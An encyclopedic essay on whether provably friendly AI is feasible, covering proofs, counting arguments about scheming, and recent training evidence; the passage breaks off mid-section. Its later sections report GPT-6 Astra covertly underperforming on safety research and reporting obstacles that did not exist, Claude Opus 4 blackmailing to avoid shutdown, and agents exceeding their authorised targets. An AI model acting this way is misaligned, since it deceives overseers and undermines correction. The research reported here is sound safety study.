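# The feasibility of provably friendly optimisation processes

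## What does "provably friendly" mean?

A provably friendly optimisation process is a hypothetical artificial intelligence (AI) system with a mathematical proof that it pursues goals that are good for people. The idea comes from AI alignment, the field that tries to get AI systems to act as people would want. Eliezer Yudkowsky set out the project of "Friendly AI" in 2001 at the Singularity Institute, a small research organisation that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Over the following years, sceptics argued that the project was close to hopeless. They made three claims, and evidence for one need not support the others. The claims are that friendly optimisers are rare, that proving a system friendly is impossible or too hard, and that provable designs lose to designs without proofs.

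### Optimisers, goals and rewrites

An optimiser is a system that searches among options and steers towards outcomes that rank high by some criterion, which is called its goal. For example, a route planner for delivery vans searches the possible routes between a start and a destination on a map and returns the one with the shortest travel time. The word "goal" does not imply desire or awareness. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) uses a thermostat as the classic case, since it steers a room towards 73 degrees by turning on the heat at 72 and the air conditioning at 74.

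Yudkowsky's later essay *Optimization* (2008) proposed a way to measure how strongly a system optimises. If there are N possible outcomes, and n of them rank at least as high as the one the system achieved, the system's power is log₂(N/n) bits. For example, if a town has 1,048,576 possible routes, a planner that finds the fastest exerts 20 bits, and one that finds the 1,024th fastest exerts 10. The companion essay *Measuring Optimization Power* stresses that the figure depends on a preference ordering and a measure on the space of outcomes (a rule for how much each outcome counts).

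A friendly optimiser has goals whose pursuit is good for people. A planner that ranks routes by travel time alone is not friendly in this sense, because it will send vans past a school at closing time if that route is fastest. Writers on Friendly AI have not agreed on what counts as good. *Work harder on tabooing "Friendly AI"*, a post on the forum LessWrong, collected their definitions. The Singularity Institute's web page asked for an AI whose actions are on the whole beneficial to humanity. Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom asked only for systems "designed to be of low risk". Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon asked for a stable and desirable utility function, which is a rule that gives every outcome a number. A machine locked in a room might meet the second definition but not the third. The post warned that people move from a broad definition to a narrow one without giving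 the argument needed to connect them.

Suppose the planner rewrites its own code to produce a successor, replacing a slow calculation of travel time with a quick estimate from distance. The successor runs faster and passes most tests, but it now ranks routes by length, so its goal has changed without anyone choosing to change it. A value-preserving system keeps the same goals as it learns, modifies itself and builds successors. Keeping the same goals matters more for AI than for van routing because AI may go through many rounds of self-improvement. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, traces this idea to the mathematician I. J. Good, who proposed in 1965 that machines would one day be smart enough to make themselves smarter, and that each improvement would make the next one possible.

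A system can preserve its values as it rewrites itself even if those values are bad. A planner that endangers schoolchildren can keep doing so through a thousand rewrites. Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, an essay mainly about how an AI might work out what humanity wants, makes this point in a list of ways to wipe out the human species. One way is to master how an AI can improve itself while keeping its goal fixed, but not how to choose a goal that does what the programmer thinks it does.

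The last term, heuristic design, covers any system that people build or train by methods that work in tests but come with no proof of how the system will behave in general. A planner trained on a million logged trips would be an example.

### What a proof about a program contains

Any such proof needs a specification, a model and a derivation. The specification states formally what the program must do. For the planner, it might require that on every map with no negative travel times, the program returns a quickest route between any two places that are connected. The model describes how the program's instructions behave and what its surroundings are like. Here the surroundings are junctions and roads with fixed travel times, and the model leaves out traffic jams unless someone adds them. The derivation uses rules of logic to get from the axioms and the model to the specification.

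Suppose the planner uses the method that Edsger Dijkstra published in 1959. It stores a best-known time for every junction, repeatedly picks the unsettled junction with the lowest such time, settles it, which fixes its time, and updates its neighbours. The proof shows that every settled time is correct. The starting point's time, zero, is correct. Assume that all times settled so far are correct, and that the program is about to settle junction J at time t. Let K be the first unsettled junction on any other route to J. Reaching K by this route takes at least K's best-known time, which is at least t, because otherwise the program would have picked K. The stretch from K to J cannot take less than zero, so the other route takes at least t, and t is correct.

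These few lines cover every possible map, which no amount of test driving can do. But they depend on the assumption about negative times and prove nothing about a bridge that closed this morning.

For larger programs, people write the derivation in a formal language and have a machine check it, because they do not trust themselves to check it by reading. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026), an essay by a developer of the verified compiler CertiRocq, explains that a human or a machine can construct the proof by any method, and a small program called a proof checker then confirms that each step follows the rules. Checking a finished proof is routine, whereas Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in the 1930s that no algorithm can decide, for every statement, whether a proof of it exists. The essay concludes that a user of verified software has to trust only the specification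 and the checker.

The checker is itself a program, so Davis (2009), in *A Self-Verifying Theorem Prover*, asked "who verifies the verifier?" Davis began with a checker that accepts only the most primitive steps and is simple enough that people can convince themselves it is sound by reading it.

Formal proofs used to take much more human labour. By the CertiRocq developer's figures, the proof for seL4, the core of an operating system, took about 20 person-years and 200,000 lines. The same developer had an AI model write a 7,800-line proof about a compiler in roughly 96 hours, while a comparable proof had earlier taken several months by hand. The developer's essay also warns that such models sometimes weaken a theorem to make it easier to prove, without flagging the change. A checker will accept a valid proof of the weaker theorem, so somebody still has to read the specification.

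People also use "verifier" more broadly to mean a procedure that decides whether a system meets its specification. A verifier is sound if it never approves a system that fails its specification, and complete if it approves every system that meets it. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, because a verifier that rejects every system is sound.

### Three kinds of proof

With an AI in place of the route planner, "provably friendly" has stood for proofs of three quite different statements.

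An outcome proof would establish that running the system leads to good results in the world. For the planner, that might mean that its routes cause no harm to anyone. The specification must then define harm, and the model must include brakes, drivers and children. *Provably safe systems* (2023) uses the language of proof in roughly this way for specific dangers. It describes an infrastructure in which DNA synthesis machines run only with a proof of safety and chip factories sell only processors with provable safety checks.

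A structure proof concerns how a program works internally. For example, one could prove that only the planner's ranking module selects routes and that no other part of the program can overwrite the ranking. This would give some reason for confidence about what the vans will do, but it would not directly prove anything about their behaviour.

A preservation proof establishes that if the planner accepts a rewrite, its successor will rank routes by the same criterion. The theorem can represent this criterion with a symbol, G, and the proof holds whatever G is, so researchers can work on preservation without first settling what is good. For the same reason, a preservation proof cannot by itself show that a system is friendly.

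*Creating Friendly AI* contained the aims behind all of these. It defined Friendly AI as the production of "human-benefiting, non-human-harming actions" in systems advanced enough to make real-world plans. It split the work into getting particular decisions right (content), building a system that can learn what is friendly (acquisition), and building one that wants to learn it (structure). Yudkowsky held that only structure was unique to the field. He required friendliness to survive drastic changes in the system's intelligence and architecture. He also considered programmer error nearly certain, so he wanted a design that could recover from it.

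Critics often accused Yudkowsky of promising "provably friendly" AI. Muehlhauser, who then ran MIRI, could not find him using those words, as he reported in MIRI's 2013 *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don't Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness*. Muehlhauser guessed that if Yudkowsky had used the phrase, he probably meant proofs about the system's internal structure and not about its behaviour in the physical world. MIRI's staff tried to avoid the phrase because people so often took it for a 100% guarantee.

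In October 2014 Muehlhauser added some passages that a reader had sent in. In 2008 Yudkowsky had written of "provably correct Friendly AI" without explaining it, and in December of that year he wrote of a mind capable of "provably correct or provably noncatastrophic self-modifications". The oldest passage, a mailing-list comment from September 2005, was the clearest. In it Yudkowsky compared an AI's rewrites of itself to the design of processor chips, which engineers can prove correct with machine help if humans choose the intermediate lemmas. He wrote that proof is attractive because, if the axioms are consistent, a proof of ten thousand steps is as reliable as one of ten. It does not give certainty, since the axioms might be inconsistent.

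So most of what Yudkowsky said about proof concerned preservation. In his later post announcing *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, a 2013 paper on agents that approve successors with goals like their own, he disclaimed any promise of absolute safety. He wanted something like proof so that no rewrite would add its own independent chance of catastrophe. Much of the quarrel over "provably friendly AI" has therefore been between critics of outcome proofs and people who were mostly working on preservation proofs. Both sides contributed to the confusion, because the project existed for the sake of outcomes and phrases like "provably correct Friendly AI" suggested that the outcomes themselves would be proved.

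### What doubt remains after a proof

Muehlhauser's main point was that even when a proof is finished, either the specification or the proof may be wrong. He took his examples from cryptography, where "provably secure" has been a selling point for decades. In 1979 Michael Rabin showed that anyone who could break his encryption system could also factor large numbers, a task that mathematicians assume is hard but have not proved to be. Ron Rivest soon noticed that an attacker could break the system much more easily by tricking the user into decrypting a message the attacker had chosen. Rabin's theorem was still correct, but its formal description of an attack had left out that trick. Security proofs also usually leave out the power a computer draws and the radiation it gives off, and attackers have used both.

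Muehlhauser's example of a wrong proof was a digital signature scheme that Boldyreva and colleagues presented in 2007 with a four-page security proof. Two years later Hwang and colleagues showed that the scheme was easy to break, and the proof turned out to contain an error nobody had noticed. It is hard to say how common such errors are. Gwern Branwen's essay *The Existential Risk of Math Errors* gathers anecdotes, including an editor's estimate that perhaps half the proofs in newly reviewed papers were wrong, although most of the results were true. Machine checking greatly reduces the risk of such errors, but it does not protect against a bad specification. Muehlhauser expected friendliness to be much harder to specify than security or ordinary safety, because specifying it takes a good deal of philosophy. He argued for proof on the grounds that it gives more confidence than one could otherwise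 have.

### The sceptical argument

No single author states the whole case against provably friendly optimisers. Assembled from several, it runs as follows.

1. Friendly optimisers are a small part of all possible optimisers, and provably friendly ones are a smaller part still.
2. Proofs about powerful systems run into limits of logic and computation.
3. Nobody can specify friendliness precisely enough to prove anything about it.
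4. Provable designs are computationally inferior to heuristic designs.
5. So provably friendly optimisers are unlikely to be what people build.

The first premise is based on the picture in *Optimization*, where cars are a vanishing fraction of the ways to arrange a car's atoms and good goals are only some of the goals an optimiser could have. "Small" only makes sense given a measure on the space of possible optimisers. The second half adds that a system may be friendly even if nobody can prove it.

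Theorems support the second premise. Legg (2006), in *Is There an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, showed that the analysis of prediction algorithms beyond a moderate level of complexity is limited by Gödel incompleteness, which means that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some truths unproved. *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) shows that, under strict definitions, a system that never makes a false claim and is trusted not to cannot always match human ability. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, proves that no algorithm for certifying the safety of highly expressive systems can be infallible, complete and tractable at once.

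The third premise most affects outcome proofs, which need a definition of good results. The LessWrong post on definitions quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who judged in 2006 that Friendly AI was probably unachievable "for basic conceptual reasons".

In *Evaluating the feasibility of SI's plan* (2013), Joshua Fox and Kaj Sotala wrote that a team willing to use all sorts of imperfect techniques would have a decisive lead over one that worked from pure theory. They added that even a design proved friendly would pick up compromises and errors as it was turned into a working program, so the program itself would not be provably friendly.

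The fullest statement of the conclusion is *on the possible futility of friendly ai research*, a 2016 blog post by a blogger writing as Artir. Artir argued that technology advances by tinkering, so the first superintelligence will probably surprise whoever is experimenting at the time. Artir also argued that even if a careful team came first, others would follow before its system could stop them, and one of those later systems would not be proven friendly. Artir later added a note that was more optimistic about Friendly AI.

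Defenders of provably friendly optimisation must show that it is possible to prove something worthwhile about a system powerful enough to matter, under assumptions that hold closely enough in the real world. They must also show that people could build such a system in time and at a bearable cost, or could keep unproven systems from making it irrelevant.

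## Are friendly optimisers rare, and does rarity make them unlikely?

The sceptical argument starts from the premise that friendly optimisers are a small part of all possible optimisers. This premise is about what could exist, so predicting what people will build takes another step. Most of the dispute is about that step.

### The case for rarity

In 2012, the philosopher Nick Bostrom stated the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. Dijkstra's route-finding method is a small example, because it works equally well whether it is minimising minutes, litres of fuel or speed cameras passed. If the thesis holds for minds in general, an AI won't necessarily become friendly just because it becomes more intelligent. In *Counting Arguments and AI*, Gyges disputes most of what people have built on the thesis but accepts that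 it is roughly correct, with the reservation that intelligence and goals are sometimes slightly related.

By itself, the thesis shows only that unfriendly optimisers are possible. Yudkowsky went further in 2008, in a passage that Gyges quotes. He asked readers to picture all the minds that someone could specify in a trillion bits or less. A claim about every such mind has two to the trillionth power chances to be false, while a claim that at least one of them has some property has just as many chances to be true. Human minds, which all have the same brain parts, make up a tiny part of this set.

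A huge space could still contain mostly friendly minds, so the argument also needs a reason to think that friendly minds are rare. Yudkowsky gave one in his 2009 essay *Value Is Fragile*, arguing that human values have many parts and that losing a single part could ruin the result. One of his examples is an AI that has nearly every human value but lacks boredom, the dislike of repetition. It might fill the future with one excellent experience, replayed over and over.

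Suppose that friendliness has 100 parts and that a system has an even chance of getting each part right. If the chances are independent, the system gets every part right with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 8 × 10⁻³¹. This result depends heavily on the assumption of independence. A system that learned its values from human writing might get many of the parts right or wrong together.

### The arithmetic

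A more general calculation treats a goal as a string of bits. Suppose that a machine takes its goal from a series of coin flips, and that a friendly goal takes K bits to pin down in the machine's language. The first flip matches the friendly description with probability 1/2, the first two flips match it with probability 1/4, and all K flips match it with probability 2⁻ᴷ. If K is 1,000, which is as much information as 125 typed characters can hold, the probability is

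2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 9.3 × 10⁻³⁰².

The observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Picking one marked atom from all of them at random, three times in a row, would be far more likely.

Nobody has measured K, and 1,000 is only an illustration. There may also be many friendly goals, but even if 2¹⁰⁰ different 1,000-bit strings described friendly goals, their combined probability would be only 2⁻⁹⁰⁰, or about 1.2 × 10⁻²⁷¹.

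The probability of a friendly goal depends on the machine's language, because K depends on what information the machine already has. Suppose the owner of the delivery vans wants the planner to avoid schools. If the planner's map contains only junctions and travel times, the owner has to list every street with a school on it, which may take thousands of bits. If the map already marks the schools, a short instruction can refer to them. An AI that has learned from human writing has some representation of what people mean by "good" or "helpful". If 20 bits were enough to point to it, the friendly goal would have a probability of 2⁻²⁰, or about one in a million.

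One in a million is still rare. Pointers to other concepts would be just as short, and most concepts make terrible goals. But one in a million is far larger than 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, and the difference comes entirely from changing the assumption about what the machine knew before it received a goal.

### The choice of measure

The coin-flip calculation gives short descriptions more weight than long ones. Other ways of weighting goals give different answers, and some are just as natural. The simplest gives every goal equal weight. Suppose there are 1,048,576 possible outcomes, 1,024 of them are good for people, and a goal is a ranking of the outcomes from best to worst. In a ranking picked uniformly at random, every outcome is equally likely to come first, so the probability that a good outcome comes first is 1/1,024.

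Now suppose that someone describes the good outcomes in more detail, splitting each one into 1,024 versions that differ in the colour of people's front doors. If the bad outcomes stay as they were, there are now 1,048,576 good outcomes and 1,047,552 bad ones. A random ranking then has about an even chance of putting a good outcome on top, even though only the description of the worlds has changed.

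This problem is much older than AI. *Counting arguments in AI safety*, a 2026 post on LessWrong, illustrates it with a paradox named after the mathematician Joseph Bertrand. The paradox concerns the probability that a random line across a circle is longer than a side of an equilateral triangle whose corners lie on the circle. The probability is 1/3 if we choose the line's two endpoints at random. It is 1/2 if we choose a random point along a radius and draw the line through it at a right angle to the radius. It is 1/4 if we choose the line's midpoint at random from anywhere inside the circle. Each method spreads probability evenly over a different set of possibilities, so the question has no single answer until we specify how the line is chosen.

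When there are infinitely many goals with no natural limit, they cannot all be given equal weight. Weighting by simplicity avoids this problem because each extra bit in a goal's description halves its weight, which keeps the total finite. But the weights still depend on the programming language used for the descriptions. Translating descriptions from one language to another adds at most a fixed number of bits, c, which can change a goal's weight by a factor of up to 2ᶜ. If c is large, a friendly goal could be very unlikely under one language and likely under another.

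One commenter on the LessWrong post gave a good defence of the rarity claim, pointing out that there are many ways to spread uncertainty over possible minds, and that in almost none of them do minds that value human happiness take up a large share. To make friendly minds common, someone has to put a lot of specific information into the weighting. The front-door example does this, since nobody would have split only the good outcomes without knowing which ones they were.

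The post's author called this a counting argument about counting arguments and replied with an example from biology. The author guessed that only a vanishingly small fraction of the DNA sequences that would produce an organism at least as intelligent as a mouse would produce one with legs, because most would produce blobs of brain. Yet legs are common in intelligent animals because evolution selects for them. The author added that nobody really knows how hard it is to set up a process that selects as reliably for not killing people.

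The two sides disagree less than they seem to. The commenter is right that friendly goals are rare under any weighting that contains no information about people, and the author is right that the way people build a system may contain a lot of that information. The commenter also sketched how the two points fit together, using numbers made up on the spot. A random neural network that happened to be superintelligent might have one chance in 10⁹⁹⁹⁹ of being friendly. One built from a model that had learned to predict human text might have a 20% chance, and further training might raise that to 50%. On this view, estimating the chance of friendliness depends almost entirely on finding out what training does, and hardly at all on the initial count.

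### From rare to unlikely

Sorting programs show that something rare among the possibilities can still be common in practice. Five different numbers can be listed in 120 orders, and for each of these a program could return any of the 120. So there are 120¹²⁰, or about 3 × 10²⁴⁹, ways for a program to behave on such lists, and only one of them always returns the numbers in increasing order. By this count, correct sorting programs are almost as rare as friendly goals with K = 1,000, but nearly every computer has several because people write them deliberately.

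The probability that the building process produces a friendly system is the sum of its chances of producing each possible friendly system. A friendly system that makes up a negligible share of all possible systems can still account for most of that sum if the builders aim at it.

The same point holds for provably friendly systems, which are rarer still. Most programs have no proof of correctness, but a programmer can build a program and its proof from the same idea instead of searching through random programs for one that has a proof. Insertion sort, for example, keeps the front part of the list in order and inserts each new number into its place there. If the front part was in order before a step, it is in order afterwards, so when it covers the whole list, the list is sorted.

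However, a programmer who writes a sorting program knows exactly what "sorted" means and can easily check the result, whereas people who train an AI do not write down its goals. They set up a process that adjusts the system until it performs well on examples, so the chance of getting a friendly system depends on how well those examples distinguish friendly systems from unfriendly ones.

In principle, examples can do this very quickly. If each yes-or-no test rules out half of the remaining goals by weight, and the friendly goal passes every test, then 1,000 tests make up for a starting probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. Developers train modern systems on far more examples than that.

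A test helps only if friendly and unfriendly systems give different results. Suppose that each friendly system has 1,000 look-alikes, which behave well in every test the builders can run and badly elsewhere. If each look-alike is as likely as the friendly system before testing, the odds of a friendly system against a look-alike are 1 to 1,000, and they stay the same however many tests the system passes. Rarity makes friendly systems unlikely when the selection process cannot tell them from their look-alikes and has no other tendency to favour either.

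### The dispute over counting arguments

Of the AIs that only look friendly, alignment researchers worry most about schemers, which behave well in training because they have worked out that this will help them gain power later for some other purpose. *Scheming AIs*, a report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, describes a counting argument for expecting them. A model needs fairly specific goals to do well in training for honest reasons, but almost any long-term goal gives a model a reason to scheme. So there are "more" schemers, and other things being equal, training should produce one.

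Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope (2024) replied with a parody in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many numbers, called weights, which training adjusts little by little to reduce the program's errors. A network that has learned a general rule must give specific answers to new questions, whereas one that has only memorised its training examples can give any answer. In the parody, training should produce a memoriser because there are "more" of them.

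One network learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples, even though almost all the ways of answering that agree with those examples are useless on new questions. There are 100 million possible questions and 19,999 possible answers to each, so about 10⁴³⁰'⁰⁹⁶'⁵⁶¹ ways of answering all the questions agree with the examples.

Belrose and Pope cited work by Tom Goldstein and colleagues showing that networks can represent the useless functions. Goldstein's team rewarded networks for failing on unseen examples, and got networks that were nearly perfect on the training data but no better than chance on new data. These bad networks lay close to the good ones that ordinary training finds. In one experiment, training passed through a region full of bad solutions, which scored below 53% on new data, and ended at a solution that scored 98.5%.

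Belrose and Pope blamed the principle of indifference, the rule that all possibilities should get equal probability when there is no known reason to favour any. The rule works for dice because people design dice to land on each face equally often. They also doubted that a trained AI has a separate component for its goal, which training could fill with any goal. On their view, a network learns many habits that apply in different contexts, and a "goal" is people's summary of those habits. They put the chance that scheming would arise spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

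Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, answered that the parody counts functions, meaning complete tables of questions and answers, when it should count the programs or settings of weights that produce them. Another commenter gave the example of a network that amounts to a program file of one megabyte, or 8 million bits. If a table of memorised examples takes up half the file, the other half can contain anything, so there are 2⁴'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ such files. To extend the example, suppose that a general rule for addition fits into 8,000 bits. That leaves 7,992,000 bits free, so 2⁷'⁹⁹²'⁰⁰⁰ files contain the rule. Counted this way, files with the rule vastly outnumber files with the table, as the experiments would lead one to expect.

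Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, pointed out that counting and simplicity are closely related, because a short description leaves more bits free to vary. He applied this to goals, noting that a list that runs "the goal is aardvark, the goal is abacus" and so on is much longer than a list that contains only "the goal is helpfulness". If a system is able to scheme, every goal on the long list fits the training data, since the best way to pursue any of them is to give the right answers until training ends.

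Hubinger's repair makes the argument depend on how many settings of the weights produce each kind of mind, and nobody has worked out those numbers for goals. Belrose and Pope saw no reason why results about idealised programs should carry over to neural networks. Hubinger agreed that he had no airtight proof that deception is likely, and maintained only that the style of reasoning is sound. Alex Turner, who wrote a companion memo to Belrose and Pope's essay, thought that alignment research rested partly on confused ideas of this sort.

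Carlsmith's own reply was a non-mathematical example. Suppose Bob went to a restaurant in a city with 1,000 Chinese restaurants, 100 Mexican ones and one Indian one. Someone who knows nothing about Bob's tastes would guess that he ate at a Chinese one. Suppose they then learn that Bob played golf on another day off, although the city has 1,000 cinemas and only 100 golf courses. This shows that a guess based on counting can be wrong, but it gives little reason to stop guessing Chinese.

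Similarly, Carlsmith argued that the fact that networks do not merely memorise is evidence against scheming only if the same tendency of training works against both memorising and scheming. The obvious candidate is a preference for simplicity, but it is not clear whether that would favour schemers. A schemer can have a simpler goal, but it needs extra reasoning to decide when to pretend, which Carlsmith thought mattered more. Belrose and Pope added that networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when the inputs change a little, while a schemer has to change its behaviour completely when it notices a subtle sign that nobody is watching.

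I think the most useful difference between memorising and scheming is how easily people can detect them.

A memoriser fails when tested on new questions, and researchers spent decades discarding methods that failed this way. A capable schemer would answer the new questions correctly, so the same test would not rule it out.

A video-game experiment by Langosco and colleagues, raised in the comments on Belrose and Pope's essay, supports both sides. A system was trained on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, so "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same score, and it learned to go right. When the researchers moved the coin in a couple of percent of the levels, the problem went away, so a small amount of well-chosen data was enough to correct what the system learned. To do the same against a schemer, researchers would need examples in which the system wrongly believes that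 nobody is checking.

Some pessimists also argue from the selection process itself. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* criticises Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's thesis that AIs trained by anything like current methods will have preferences very different from human ones. They support the thesis by analogy with evolution, which favoured whatever spread genes but produced people who use contraception. The critique objects that this is closer to an extended metaphor than to a testable theory. The objection is reasonable, but the analogy is at least about what selection produces, so experiments on trained systems can provide evidence for or against it.

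### What training has selected so far

The best-known experiments concern emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in general. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) further trained OpenAI's language model GPT-4o on examples that gave users insecure code without warning them about the flaws. The resulting model's answers included malicious advice on subjects unrelated to code and claims that AIs should enslave humans.

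Owain Evans, one of the researchers, described control experiments in a talk on the work, also titled *Emergent Misalignment*. Secure code produced no misalignment, and insecure code mostly produced none when the user had asked for it and given a reason. So the change in the model's behaviour depended both on the flaws in the code and on whether the examples showed somebody deceiving a user.

The size of the effect is uncertain. A critical comment on the follow-up study *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* puts the rate of misaligned answers at 4–5% for a smaller model, Qwen-2.5-32B, and at 6% in a replication. The commenter objected that the much more striking headline results depended on questions that were hand-picked or resembled the training data. The original team warned in *Open problems in emergent misalignment* that models trained identically except for the random seed differ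 in how misaligned they become, and that tiny changes to the questions can matter a lot. Still, the effect is well established. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), researchers have since produced it in several model families, sometimes with harmless training data.

A model trained to write bad code can become bad in general, even though learning only to write bad code would satisfy the training. Soligo and colleagues (2026) found in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* that models can learn the narrow behaviour alone, but that the general solution is measurably more stable and efficient. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) summarises related findings, including that models trained on different harmful datasets converge towards a shared internal representation of misalignment. This is the most direct recent evidence on what simplicity means for a trained network.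 The easy solutions seem to reuse a broad concept the model already has, much as the van owner's instruction was short because the map already marked the schools.

If so, Yudkowsky's many parts of value may not be independent. Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten post *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* recounts that some people in AI safety, including Yudkowsky, took emergent misalignment as very good news, because if a few bad examples can make a model bad in general, a few good examples might make one good in general.

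The same post describes a contrary result. In August 2026 Richard Qi and colleagues at Anthropic deliberately trained a version of their model Claude on tasks that rewarded cheating. It cheated readily on anything that looked like a graded task, but elsewhere it behaved no worse than the ordinary model, and it refused to help with a terrorist plot. The researchers could get it to comply with a harmful request by telling it that the request would be graded and making the grader visible. The bad behaviour stayed tied to signs of grading. No theory yet predicts when training will spread a trait widely, and Soligo and colleagues report that experts surveyed in advance failed to predict emergent misalignment.

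It is also hard to tell from training data what a model will learn. Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) showed in a controlled test that training on data that an automated monitor does not flag as harmful can still cause misaligned behaviour in a small research model (*Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*).

These experiments were designed to produce bad behaviour, but in November 2026 OpenAI reported a case that nobody had intended. Its staff had noticed that GPT-6 Astra, when helping with safety research, would abandon working solutions and report obstacles that did not exist. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the main result in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*. On matched coding tasks, Astra completed about 10% of the graded items when the task looked like safety research and about 16% when it looked like research on making AI more capable. The previous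 model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no gap.

According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, a Chinese news report on the study, the two versions of each task had the same technical content and differed only in names, comments and documentation. Leaving out open refusals reduced the gap from 6 percentage points to 5, and leaving out every run in which the model's written reasoning contained even a brief ethical doubt reduced it to 0.75. Telling the model to be careful made the gap 50% larger. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra was strategically trying to obstruct safety research, and considered excessive caution the simplest explanation.

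The most important fact for the question of selection is that the gap grew during reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for outputs that a grader scores highly. It rose from close to zero to 6 points. OpenAI also found that one of its graders tended to score quiet underperformance above both open refusal and a complete job, but could not establish that this grader was the cause.

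People disagreed about how alarming this was. Soares took it as a sign that developers have no idea what is going on inside their models. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon thought the model was merely uncomfortable with tasks such as training other models to misbehave. Either way, Astra does not look like a system with a random goal. It seems to have learned something close to what its developers wanted, a reluctance to do dangerous work, and to have combined it with concealment. This is only slightly reassuring, because some goals close to the intended one could be worse for people than a goal that has nothing to do with them.

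### How close training can get

There is also good evidence that developers can correct faults like these once they find them. In 2025 Anthropic gave its model Claude Opus 4 control of a fictional company's email. The messages revealed that an executive was having an affair and was about to take the model offline. The Indian Express' *Anthropic says internet posts about ‘Evil AI’ behind Claude’s blackmail threats* reports that the model used blackmail in up to 96% of scenarios that threatened its goals or existence, and that by May 2026 Anthropic had eliminated the behaviour in its Claude models.

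*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic did this. According to the Indian Express, training on examples of safe behaviour had only a small effect. Training worked better when it included admirable reasons for acting safely, and when it added conversations in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave principled advice. In those conversations the model was an adviser and nobody was threatening to shut it down, so the improvement had to carry over to a different kind of situation. That is what one would hope to see if good behaviour generalises as bad behaviour does.

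Other results are similar. Anthropic's researchers had AI systems devise training methods against ten known faults, including deception and flattery. Chen, Wen and Kirchner found in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* that the best methods significantly reduced these faults while largely preserving the models' general abilities. After OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems during a test, OpenAI built an evaluation of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without production safeguards, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement gives the newer model's rate as 0%.

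Selection also continues after training, because a company can decline to release a trained model. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* reports that OpenAI withheld that model because it explained its actions less reliably and was worse at staying within the limits users set. Companies also select for what customers will pay for, which may or may not favour the same systems.

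The best current evidence suggests that trained systems do not have goals drawn at random from a vast space. Random goals would be unlikely to produce models that are helpful in most conversations and whose faults largely disappear after a few months of work. A system trained on human writing and feedback starts out close to human concepts, and developers can usually move it closer in the respects they measure.

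The problem is the faults that benchmarks do not measure. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* acknowledges that some faults are too rare or too new to have a benchmark, and that the team did not check whether the improvements would survive a lot of further training on other tasks. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes four further kinds of failure in leading models, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud. Some faults are subtle. According to Qureshi's summary of an interview with Evans, Claude gave a lower probability that the AI investment bubble would burst if the user mentioned possibly investing in Anthropic, but not if the user mentioned Google or OpenAI.

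Good test results are also weaker evidence when a model can tell it is being tested. Transformer, a publication about AI policy, reports that GPT-6 Astra often can, and that the outside evaluator Apollo Research thought this made Apollo's tests much less informative. According to OpenAI documents that Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the next release, GPT-6.2 Astra, showed more signs of recognising tests but scored about the same on most alignment evaluations. More tests of the same sort cannot rule out a model that looks friendly but behaves well only when it recognises a test.

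Developers have begun to check whether they could catch a model with hostile aims. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage Anthropic and mixed them with two harmless ones. A human auditor working with an automated assistant identified all three saboteurs and did not accuse either of the others. But the researchers had not trained the saboteurs to hide their sabotage, so the result is only weak evidence about schemers, and Hubinger's and Carlsmith's arguments about them still have some force.

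## Why ask for proof instead of good engineering?

Developers have removed many faults from AI systems by training and testing them, without proving anything about how the systems will behave. Yudkowsky wanted proof anyway, mainly because an AI might rewrite itself a huge number of times, and even a tiny risk at each rewrite would add up. He made this argument in 2013, in reply to two critics who wanted more work on imperfect safety measures.

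### The exchange of 2013

In *Evaluating the feasibility of SI's plan*, Fox and Sotala described the Singularity Institute's plan as they understood it. The institute would develop a perfect theory of friendliness, then use it to build a safe artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with roughly the full range of human intellectual abilities, before anyone else built an AGI. Fox and Sotala agreed that the institute was ahead on theory but saw no reason to think it would be ahead on building. The AGI projects they could examine, such as the open-source project OpenCog, were big, messy systems whose parts might combine unexpectedly. Fox and Sotala wanted safety measures for systems like these, such as confining them while they were still weak.

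They compared two bets. Suppose that the theoretical project has a 10% chance of achieving complete safety. Suppose also that a project using imperfect methods has a 40% chance of working, and that if it works, the resulting system has a 40% chance of being safe. The overall chances of a safe system are

- theory: 0.10 × 1.00 = 0.10
- imperfect methods: 0.40 × 0.40 = 0.16.

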